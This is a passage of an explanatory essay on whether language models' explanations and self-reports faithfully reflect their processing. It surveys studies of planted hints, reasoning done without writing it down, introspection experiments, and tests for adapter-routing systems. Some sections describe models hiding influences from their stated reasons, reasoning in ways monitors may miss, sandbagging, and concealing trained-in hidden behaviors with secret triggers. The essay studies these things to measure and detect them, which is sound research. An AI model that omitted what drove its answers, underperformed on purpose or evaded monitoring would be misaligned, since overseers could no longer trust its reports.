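Eftekharizadeh points out that when an explanation omits the expert, the hint may have had no effect on the explanation, or may have shaped it without appearing in it. The text looks the same in both cases, so the omission doesn't show that the model invented the explanation from the answer alone. Changing the models' hidden states didn't show which had happened. In the most promising result, a control unrelated to the hint's identity reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

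Users often see only the final answer, even when the model has written out its reasoning. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the chains of thought and the visible answers separately for words related to the hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, these words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, in both texts 32.4%, only in the visible answer 0.5%, and in neither 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers contained them, while 93.0% of its chains of thought did.

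Keyword matching exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the list included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a chain of thought thousands of tokens long is much more likely to contain by accident than a short answer is. But GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained none of the listed words, which suggests that a short printed reason can leave out an influence that the longer reasoning mentions.

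A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Recent models can solve harder mathematics problems than their predecessors without writing out any working, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

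Choosing one adapter from a short list is much easier than solving a competition problem, so a capable router could probably do it without any written reasoning. Asking the router to write a reason first would not guarantee that its choice depended on that reason.

### Stated priorities and inferred ones

Planted hints are artificial, and users may care more about how a model weighs ordinary considerations. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred these weights from many choices and compared them with the models' stated priorities. In one of their three settings, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with neither drug better on all four. The model output its choice, then an answer about which attribute had mattered most.

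From 400 such problems, with several prompt versions and samples of each, the researchers fitted an equation for the probability p that the model chooses A:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βd

Here d is A's lead over B on an attribute, from −2 to 2 levels, β is the weight that the model's past choices imply for that attribute, and β₀ captures any general preference for A. The attribute whose βd does most to support the predicted choice is the inferred driver. With invented weights, and β₀ at zero, one problem might look like this:

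| Attribute | Weight β | A's lead d | Contribution βd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Durability | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to 1.7, which gives A a probability of about 85%. Safety contributes the most, even though efficacy has the larger weight, because A's lead on safety is twice its lead on efficacy. A model that named efficacy as its reason would report its usual priority but not what counted most in this case.

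Freedman and Toni tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning. On new problems, the equations predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since they named the symmetry of the drug's packaging in only about 0.3% of cases when the researchers substituted it for durability.

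The 61.0% match rate probably understates how accurate the stated reasons were. In the roughly 20% of cases where the equation predicted the wrong choice, its driver supported the drug the model rejected, so the model would hardly ever have named it. If none of those cases matched, the rate among correctly predicted choices was 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%. Near-ties between the top two contributions also account for some of the mismatches. When the researchers inferred the driver from the model's actual choice, it differed from the named attribute in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps between the top two contributions, and in 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gaps.

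Even so, errors in the equation didn't fully explain the mismatches. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed, the researchers removed one or the other from the drugs' descriptions. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. So the named attribute was often relevant, but the equation was better than the model's stated reason at identifying the attribute that mattered most.

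In every setting, extended reasoning raised the agreement between the attributes a model named and those that drove its choices for three of the four models. Agreement fell for the fourth, Ministral-3-14B, but the equation also predicted that model's choices less well, and its reasoning version was a separately trained model.

### Supplying the missing fact

A model's stated reason for rejecting an option is often that the option lacks something, so an experimenter can test the reason by adding what was missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave models a question and several short profiles, and asked them to choose one profile and explain why they had rejected another. Asked which of two films had the director who died later, Llama 3.1 8B rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, saying "the profile does not mention the director's death."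 When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to that profile and asked again, the model switched to that film. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was irrelevant but about equally long.

The clearest positive result came from three models choosing among four options. On 25 questions, a model switched to the edited option after Rastogi supplied the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence, and on 7 questions the reverse happened. The difference of 18 questions is statistically significant, but it is just under 5% of the roughly 380 questions. The difference wasn't significant with three other models (10 against 6). With six options (32 against 15), it wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

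The strongest result depended on which option was altered, not on the content of the model's reasons. With six options, Rastogi found 36 questions where an irrelevant sentence changed the choice when attached to the rejected option but not when attached to an option the model hadn't mentioned. The reverse happened on 9 questions. Perhaps the rejected option was the runner-up, so almost any change to it could change the model's choice. This makes the positive result harder to interpret, as do the differences between the supplied fact and the irrelevant sentence in fluency and in how often they mentioned other options.

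About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact the model said was missing. For the rest, a switch shows that the fact can affect a second decision. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

### Explanations that help predict behavior

The most favorable evidence comes from a different kind of test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. The observer, another language model, then predicted the original model's answer for a second patient who differed from the first in one or two respects.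 It did this once without the explanation and once with it.

The measure is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If the observer predicts 70% of the answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3. A value of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they make the predictions less accurate overall.

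On 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, explanations improved the observers' accuracy for all 18 models. The average gain was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The best explanations reduced wrong predictions by about a third. The results were similar when the observers read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

The benefit varied by subject. NSG averaged 42.8% on diabetes diagnoses but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations didn't help or made predictions worse.

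A plausible explanation might help an observer regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They take this as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it didn't require special access to the model that made the decision.

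These results are consistent with the experiments with planted hints. A patient's age or blood pressure is an obvious thing to mention when explaining a diagnosis, whereas a model has no good reason to follow a hint. Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint experiments will become less informative as better models stop following hints. That may be true of the strongest models, but hints still changed at least a fifth of the answers from each model that Young tested.

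Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observer models predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models, and in 12.9% and 15.1% for the two smallest models in their comparison. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the principle still implied continuing.

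Explanations can therefore be useful on average and wrong in a given case. Suppose an observer predicts 70 of a model's 100 answers correctly without explanations. After reading them, the observer corrects 15 of the wrong predictions but changes 6 of the right ones to wrong, which leaves 79 correct and an NSG of 30%. Someone who has to predict the model's behavior many times would benefit from reading the explanations. But a patient or a loan applicant has only one case, and can't tell from the explanation whether it is one of the 6 that mislead.

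A good score also depends on which similar cases the researchers include. If a router's stated reason for choosing a medical adapter is that the question was about diabetes, an observer can predict that it will send a question about asthma there too. The same explanation doesn't help predict which of two identical medical entries the router will pick after an operator reverses the list. Researchers who vary only the topic would therefore give the explanation a good score without testing whether it predicts the effect of list order.

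## Can a model observe and report its own processing?

The statement "I used the medical adapter" is a claim about what ran, which is simpler than a claim about why the model chose it. It will often be true, but that doesn't show that the model observed its own processing. The model may have copied the adapter's name from its prompt, guessed it from its own answer, or repeated a sentence such as "I'm a medical assistant" from the adapter's training examples.

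In Adaptive Minds, the model often cannot observe the adapters' processing. In the multi-step mode, the base model that writes the final answer receives only the adapters' text. In the single-adapter mode, if a user follows up on a medical answer by asking "Which expert did you use?", the router treats the question as a new request and may send it to the general adapter. The model then reads the medical answer much as an outsider would. It could detect the medical adapter's effect on its hidden states only if that adapter were still attached.

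### Four criteria for one sentence

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate introspection.

| Criterion | Requirement | How "I used the medical adapter" could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | The finance adapter ran. |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would change it. | The model gives this report after any health question, whichever adapter ran. |
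| Internality | The influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written. | The model infers the adapter from the medical terms in its answer. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact about its state before putting it into words. | The adapter makes the word "medical" more likely, and the model simply fills it in. |

Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with a model asked about its thoughts. The model begins "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and then adds "love" because researchers have stimulated neurons that promote that word. Until the word appeared, the network need not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love. This criterion is hard to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence on it.

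A report about an adapter could meet the first three criteria and fail the fourth. Suppose developers train every adapter in a library to answer "Which adapter are you?" with its own name. The answer would be accurate. It would also be grounded and internal, because swapping the medical adapter for the finance one would change it, even with an identical prompt and no earlier answer to read. But the name would be a memorized reply that comes with the adapter's weights. Users could rely on it to identify the attached adapter, although checking a log would be simpler. It wouldn't help them learn how the adapter had affected an answer.

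### Injecting a concept

To test grounding, researchers can change a hidden state themselves and check whether the model's report changes with it. Lindsey's method, concept injection, has four steps:

1. Record the model's hidden states just before it replies to a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for the same request with other words. The result is a vector v that represents "dust".
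2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While the model processes this question and answers it, replace the hidden states h at one layer with h + sv, where s sets the strength.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identifies the concept correctly.

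At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The vectors might have made the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything, so Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The rate of "yes" answers didn't rise.

Most trials still failed. In one, the model denied detecting the injected concept "ocean" and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Detection also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. A successful trial is evidence only that the model detected a concept and named it correctly. Anything else in the answer, such as a description of how the thought felt, may be invented.

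Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is irregular, without recognizing that its hidden states had been changed. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B told injections from ordinary trials at better than chance, but they also classified many of these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". The researchers had no access to the internals of the Claude models, so the results on Claude may have a different explanation.

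A general sense that something is irregular would do little to help a model identify an adapter. In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection begins after the model has processed part of the prompt normally. Adaptive Minds attaches an adapter for the whole request, leaving no normal processing within that request for comparison.

### From hidden state to report

Other experiments test whether a model can tell where an injection occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the injected token, or "none" if nothing had changed. Only the first token of its answer counted, so it couldn't use its own output as a clue.

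Each model located between 44% and 66% of the injections on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The models correctly answered "none" for 63% to 89% of the unaltered prompts. The researchers tested each model on the 300 concepts it had located best in a calibration round, so concepts chosen at random would probably give lower figures.

Zou and colleagues then traced how the change reaches the answer. A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affects whether a model reports any position. When the researchers reset these heads' outputs to their values from an unaltered run, the models answered "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer help select which position the model reports. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different position, that position became the most common answer in all three models. These results are strong evidence of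 grounding because they identify parts of the network through which an altered hidden state changes the report.

A model's hidden states can also contain information about an injection that the model doesn't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published versions from every stage of training. They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe trained on its hidden states. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

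Rubin and colleagues conclude that the location of an injection is easy to recover, so a model that reports it may have no wider access to its own computation. A probe could probably also learn to identify the attached adapter, since different adapters change the hidden states in different ways. Even so, the model's own reports might not use this information.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no ability in eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, to report changes to their own computation. Ferrara gave each model ordinary benchmark questions, altered part of its computation, and asked whether anything had changed. Unaltered runs measured how often the model said "yes" when nothing had changed. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that an altered run receives a higher "changed" score than an unaltered one, with ties counted as half. Chance is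 0.5, and the models scored about 0.5007.

The information was again available inside the network. In two of the models, probes detected the alterations with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report this kind of change correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the vectors used to alter the runs were absent from its training. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer tended to be lower when its computation had changed (AUROC 0.647).

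Zou and colleagues may have got such different results from Ferrara because they chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, and asked for a position instead of a yes or no. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Zou and colleagues' models had 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment with nine sentences, changing only the injection layer from 0 to 6 reduced the released model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%. Open models can apparently report some strong, well-placed changes, but nobody chooses an adapter for how easily the model can notice it.

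Training can connect a model's internal state to its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models not trained for reporting never named an injected state of pain, sadness or fear when the visible text stayed the same. With an adapter trained for reporting, they named the correct condition on all 40 held-out tasks.

### Reports that training instils

Models can also describe preferences that they have learned. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters and gave each one a type of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher total

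Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and xᵢ is the option's value on that feature. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then asked the models to make new choices and, in separate conversations, to state how heavily they weighed each feature. The models therefore couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their own choices.

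The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with those inferred from the model's choices for GPT-4o, and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this fine-tuning, the correlations were near zero (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people like in a condo can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Squaring the correlations shows that the reported weights then accounted for about 55% of the variation in the inferred weights, up from 25–29%.

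Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to give the right weights when asked. Singh and colleagues cite this caveat and call the alternative stored self-knowledge. A model could report its preferences from memory, as people report their blood type, without examining anything.

The training in reporting also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't taught. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning on choices couldn't have taught the models to report these weights, since it didn't include these characters. Stored knowledge could still explain the improvement, though, because a model's general beliefs about which cereal Jean Valjean would like might shape both its choices and its reports.

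Even a small adapter can change both a model's behavior and how it describes itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) used a rank-1 adapter in a single layer. Across four settings, between 56% and 100% of the model's responses showed awareness of the behavior it had learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier research that explains LoRA fine-tuning as acting like a constant vector added to the hidden states. An adapter that makes a model take more risks could then also make it call itself bold, without the model examining its choices. That earlier research also found that these self-descriptions become less reliable when the behavior appears only after a trigger.

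Training a model to report on its internals can teach it a shortcut. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers changed the neuron's activation directly, the reports often failed to reflect the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to rely on other signals that normally vary with the neuron, a shortcut the researchers call causal bypass.

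To prevent it, they trained the models on both natural and replaced values. Apart from a term that limits other changes to the model, the training minimizes

wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂

where L₁ is the error on natural values, L₂ is the error on values that the researchers set, and w balances the two. The reports then followed the replaced values much better and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability didn't extend to neurons or layers that were absent from the training.

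Developers could run into the same problem if they used Adaptive Minds' logs to train a model to name its adapter. Most medical questions go to the medical adapter, so the model could score well just by recognizing the subject of the question.

### Training a model to describe an adapter

Two methods train a model to describe what fine-tuning has changed in it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first train many adapters whose effects they know, and then a single reporting adapter that works with all of them. With both attached, and leaving out the fixed multipliers, a layer computes

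Wx + BAx + B′A′x

Here BA is the adapter that the model has to describe, and B′A′ is the reporting adapter.

In one experiment, each of 4,760 adapters made the model bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, whenever a message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the reporting adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100 by asking, "What topic were you trained on?" In a second experiment, the adapters had learned invented news stories, and the model had to supply the headline. A judge model scored the answers on a five-point scale. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

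| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Simply asking the model | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Reporting adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Reporting adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Simply asking the model revealed almost nothing. The reporting adapters were very good at describing the kind of change they had trained on and nearly useless for the other. Goel and colleagues trained a separate version to recover the secret codes, but it found none of the 100 codes for any of the five models they tested. The model could therefore describe an adapter's effect but not identify what triggered it.

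Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got the method to work on more kinds of behavior by using a larger model, hundreds of fine-tuned versions of it, and a second round of training that favors accurate reports over invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors that their developers had trained them not to admit. An AI investigator had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any guess was correct. It identified the behavior 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The introspection adapter itself gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

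False reports are a serious weakness. When a model has none of the behaviors the introspection adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to make it claim one anyway. One test included two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged and these rates held, only about 19% of such reports would come from a model that sandbags.

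The reports also depend on the introspection adapter's training data. Adding harmless models to its training lowered the rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that this made the adapter less likely to report harmful behavior. They believe their method brings out information already in the model, partly because a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full version's performance. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

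In both studies, researchers had deliberately given the models the behaviors they were asked to report. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues instead used models built from 213 adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face. They measured how each adapter changed the model's compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. They then asked the adapted model whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in a given category.

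The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen3-14B adapters that were not used in training. The delta-aware introspection adapter receives the base model's output and the fine-tuning adapter's correction as separate inputs.

| Method | Categories used in training | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% |
| Simply asking the model | 12.9% | 22.3% |
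| Probe on the hidden states | 66.4% | 45.0% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% |
| Delta-aware introspection adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% |

Asking the model directly gave less accurate answers than guessing. The trained versions did far better, but the best one beat always giving the most common answer by only 8 percentage points. On Gemma 3 12B, its lead was about 7 points for the familiar categories and 1 point for new ones. Accuracy understates what the trained versions learned, because always giving the same answer never identifies the less common changes. The probe was often competitive, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these scores alone don't show a clear practical advantage for introspection adapters. Unlike the probe, an introspection adapter can describe the change in words.

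### The missing test for adapters and experts

No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers ask a model which adapter from a library is attached, hide the adapter's name, and swap adapters to see whether its answer changes to match. Nor does anyone appear to have asked a mixture-of-experts model which of its experts processed a token. A separate language model generated the expert descriptions that Lasy and colleagues tested.

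Yoshida and colleagues came closest in a follow-up experiment with ten pairs of adapters. In each pair, one adapter had made the model safer in some category and the other had made it riskier. With an introspection adapter attached, both models in a pair received the same 50 questions and described their change correctly each time. Since the text was identical, the difference in their answers must have come from the fine-tuning adapters. The researchers had selected pairs that answered every question correctly, so the result shows that such reports are possible but not how common they are. The questions were also about an adapter's effect on safety, so a model could answer them without knowing which adapter it was.

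The question "What topic were you trained on?" is closer to asking which adapter is in use. A reporting adapter trained on a library's own medical, legal and finance adapters might well learn to tell them apart. But it would also change the network it reports on, and Goel and colleagues warn that it could interfere with the adapter it describes. Given the scores for simply asking a model without such training, a user has little reason to trust "I used the medical adapter" as an observation of the model's own processing.

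Reporting on experts would be harder. gpt-oss-20b activates four experts in each of its 24 layers, so a complete report would list 96 selections for every token, including the tokens of the report itself. The experts also have numbers instead of names, and the model would have to learn these numbers before it could identify any expert.

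## What would count as a test?

A model's own report is weak evidence about its adapter, so developers have to check the displayed name with external tests. These tests work best when each one changes a single thing to answer a single question.

### Six tests and their controls

In *Adaptive Minds*, each tool bundles a name, a description, a prompt template and an adapter, so replacing a whole tool changes four things at once. Each test in this table changes only the part being tested.

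| Test | Question | Control | Supports transparency | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the displayed name with the log | Did the named adapter run? | Deliberate errors and fallbacks | The display matches even then | The display names an adapter that didn't run |
| Swap adapters, same prompt | Did the choice affect the answer? | Reruns with each adapter, and a run with none | The swap changes more answers than reruns do | Reruns change just as many |
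| Put an untrained adapter under the same name | Did the adapter's training matter? | The trained adapter with the same name and prompt | Answers lose the skill in the name | Answers stay just as good |
| Exchange two names, same weights | Do effects follow the weights or the word? | Reruns with the original names | Answers stay the same | Answers change with the word |
| Plant a cause of the routing choice | Does the report reveal why? | The same requests without the cause | Reports mention the cause when it changes the choice, and only then | Reports omit it, or mention it regardless |
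| Ask observers to predict behavior on new requests | Does the name help people anticipate the system? | No name, and a random name | Only the true name raises accuracy | Accuracy stays the same, or any name raises it |

The log check is the simplest test, but ordinary requests will include few cases where the displayed name is likely to be wrong. Operators can create such cases by giving the software an unusable routing reply or by deliberately loading the wrong file. If the interface displays "medical" while the finance adapter is attached, it is probably showing the name the program requested.

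A test that swaps one adapter for another also needs a run with no adapter. Lee and colleagues found that adapters from the wrong domain often scored below the base model. If replacing a medical adapter with a creative-writing one ruins an answer, the creative-writing adapter may have done the harm even if the medical one contributed nothing.

The requests should also resemble real use. Ge trained one adapter on both invented languages. It beat the two specialists on isolated tasks, getting 44 of 50 translations right and passing 360 of 500 program tests, but it passed none of 200 longer tasks.

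Someone should hand-check the program that counts changed answers. In 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check, an early version of the scoring rule recorded the option the model had just rejected. Without a correction, the rule would have produced six significant results instead of four.

The untrained adapter serves as a placebo. It loads and appears in the log like any other adapter, and its name, description and prompt template are unchanged, but it adds nothing to the base model's computation because its B matrix is still zero. If the "medical" answers are just as good with this blank adapter, their quality comes from the template or the base model. Adaptive Minds' legal adapter would probably beat its untrained version on contract clauses, where the base model scored zero, but the medical adapter might not, since the finance adapter did equally well on medical exam questions.

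A variant fills A and B with random numbers, scaled so that the correction is as large as the trained one. This tests whether any correction of that size would have changed the answers. If the trained adapter outperforms the random one, that is only weak evidence of medical skill, because random corrections will usually make the answers worse.

A tester can keep the adapter file fixed for each request and swap the words "medical" and "finance" wherever the answering model would read them. If the answers change, the word influenced them as part of the prompt. Testers can also show readers the same answer under different labels. If people trust it more under "medical", the label affects trust regardless of which adapter ran.

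Swapping the names and descriptions of the medical and finance adapters before routing would send diabetes questions to the finance adapter, now labeled "medical". The router reads only text about the adapters, so it couldn't detect the swap.

The tester might plant a cause by adding a rule to the routing prompt, such as "prefer the medical adapter if the request contains a number", and running the router with and without it. An explicit rule is easy to put into words, so not disclosing it is more damaging than not mentioning the order of a list. But the test should also include causes that resemble natural ones. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, trained classifiers on hidden states from artificial examples of unfaithful reasoning. Classifiers trained on examples from models told to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards failed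 to recognize reasoning that human experts had marked as unfaithful. Those trained on cases where a hint had changed the answer succeeded in some settings.

A system that shows only the adapter's name doesn't reveal any of these causes. This is a fault only if its designers claim that the name explains the model's behavior.

Observers can often guess the adapter from a request's topic, so the test should include requests where the topic doesn't match what the adapter does, such as a question about a painter that needs a database query. Without such requests, observers would learn little from seeing the adapter's name.

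### An invented example

The results below are invented. Suppose a company tests an assistant that prints the chosen adapter's name and a one-sentence reason for the choice. The test uses 1,000 requests, and observers make one prediction for each.

| Test | Invented result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Name and log | 990 of 1,000 names match | 990 / 1,000 = 99% |
| Adapter swap | The swap changes 60 answers, a plain rerun 40 | 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points |
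| Observers | 70% correct without the name, 71% with it | 0.01 / 0.30 = 3.3% of the possible improvement |
| Planted rule | The rule drives 300 choices, and 30 reasons disclose it | 30 / 300 = 10% |

The company may claim that, for about 99% of requests like these, the name identifies the adapter that ran. With 1,000 requests, the true rate probably lies between 98.2% and 99.5%. The company should still examine the ten mismatches. If all ten came from the only 20 requests that triggered a fallback, the name would be wrong for half of the requests where something had already gone wrong.

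At most, the swap supports the claim that the company's choice of adapter had a small effect on the answers in this comparison. The swap changed 60 answers, but rerunning the original adapter would change about 40 anyway. If no request changed in both comparisons, the standard error of the difference is √(60 + 40) = 10 answers, so the excess of 20 is two standard errors, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. The company also needs reruns with the replacement adapter. If two runs with that adapter differed on 80 requests, the average noise would be (40 + 80) / 2 = 60, and the excess would disappear.

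An improvement of one percentage point, or ten more correct predictions out of 1,000, isn't enough to show that the adapter's name helps people predict the system. If showing the name corrected 60 wrong predictions and spoiled 50 right ones, the standard error of the gain would be √110, or about 10.5 predictions, so the gain could easily be luck. Even if it were real, it would be only a thirtieth of the possible improvement, measured by Mayne and colleagues' normalized gain.

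The printed reasons do worst. They omitted the rule in 270 of the 300 cases where it decided the choice, so the company can't say that they reveal why the router chose an adapter. The company also has to check the other 700 requests, where the rule didn't decide the choice. If 70 of those reasons mention the rule too, the rate is 10% in both groups, and a mention wouldn't help the company tell whether the rule had mattered.

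An accurate notice to users might read: "This label shows which adapter our software ran, but not why. Another adapter would often have given the same answer." The company didn't run the placebo or the name exchange, so it can't justify adding that the adapter's training improved the answers.

### Removing a part to see whether it mattered

Running a system without its adapter is an ablation, and researchers had a standard way of scoring such tests before adapters became common. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for explanations that highlight words in a text. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and m the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

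comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a film review is positive, and the explanation highlights "a quiet triumph". Without these words, the model's confidence is 50%, and this drop of 0.40 is the comprehensiveness score. With only these words, its confidence is 85%, and this drop of 0.05 is the sufficiency score. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, even though the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the words it supposedly relied on.

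Removing any words can lower a model's confidence, so DeYoung and colleagues also tested the removal of random words. On film reviews, comprehensiveness, which measures the drop in confidence, was 0.187 for the best of three highlighting methods and 0.058 for random words. Nearly a third of the best method's score could therefore be achieved without knowing which words mattered.

For an adapter, comprehensiveness is the probability of the original answer with the adapter minus its probability without it. Sufficiency has no direct counterpart for a single adapter, which can't run without the base model, but it does have one for a blend of adapters. If a system combines 20 adapters and displays the name of one, a tester can keep that adapter, remove the other 19, and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

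*Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) applies both scores to networks whose experts have assigned roles, such as handling information found only in images. It removes input features rather than experts, so the scores test whether the highlighted features mattered but not whether each expert performs its role.

For both scores, the probability may drop because the altered text is unusual rather than because it has lost evidence. Training fits a network's weights to the kinds of input it receives, and a text missing its most important words may be unlike any of them. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) warns that predictions on such corrupted sentences are unlikely to come from the same reasoning as predictions on the originals. Similarly, if a tester deletes an expert,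 the next layer may receive hidden states unlike those it learned to process.

Researchers can partly correct for the abnormal inputs that removal creates. Kim and colleagues replaced each removed feature with its average value, which is less abnormal than a gap, and compared the result with random masking. Researchers can also retrain the model after each removal, which DeYoung and colleagues did not do. The retrained model has been trained on shortened inputs, but it is a different model and may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

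Separately trained adapters largely avoid this problem, because removing one restores the base model, which developers trained to work alone. An adapter trained jointly with others doesn't have this advantage, and neither does the random-number placebo, which puts the network in a state it wasn't trained for.

If cleanly removing the medical adapter leaves the answer unchanged, the adapter wasn't necessary. It may still have contributed to the answer when it was attached, because the base model may have another way to reach the same result. A swap therefore measures how much the answer depends on the choice of adapter, which is what a user choosing between adapters needs to know, but it doesn't show how the model produced the original answer.

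### What do faithfulness tests measure?

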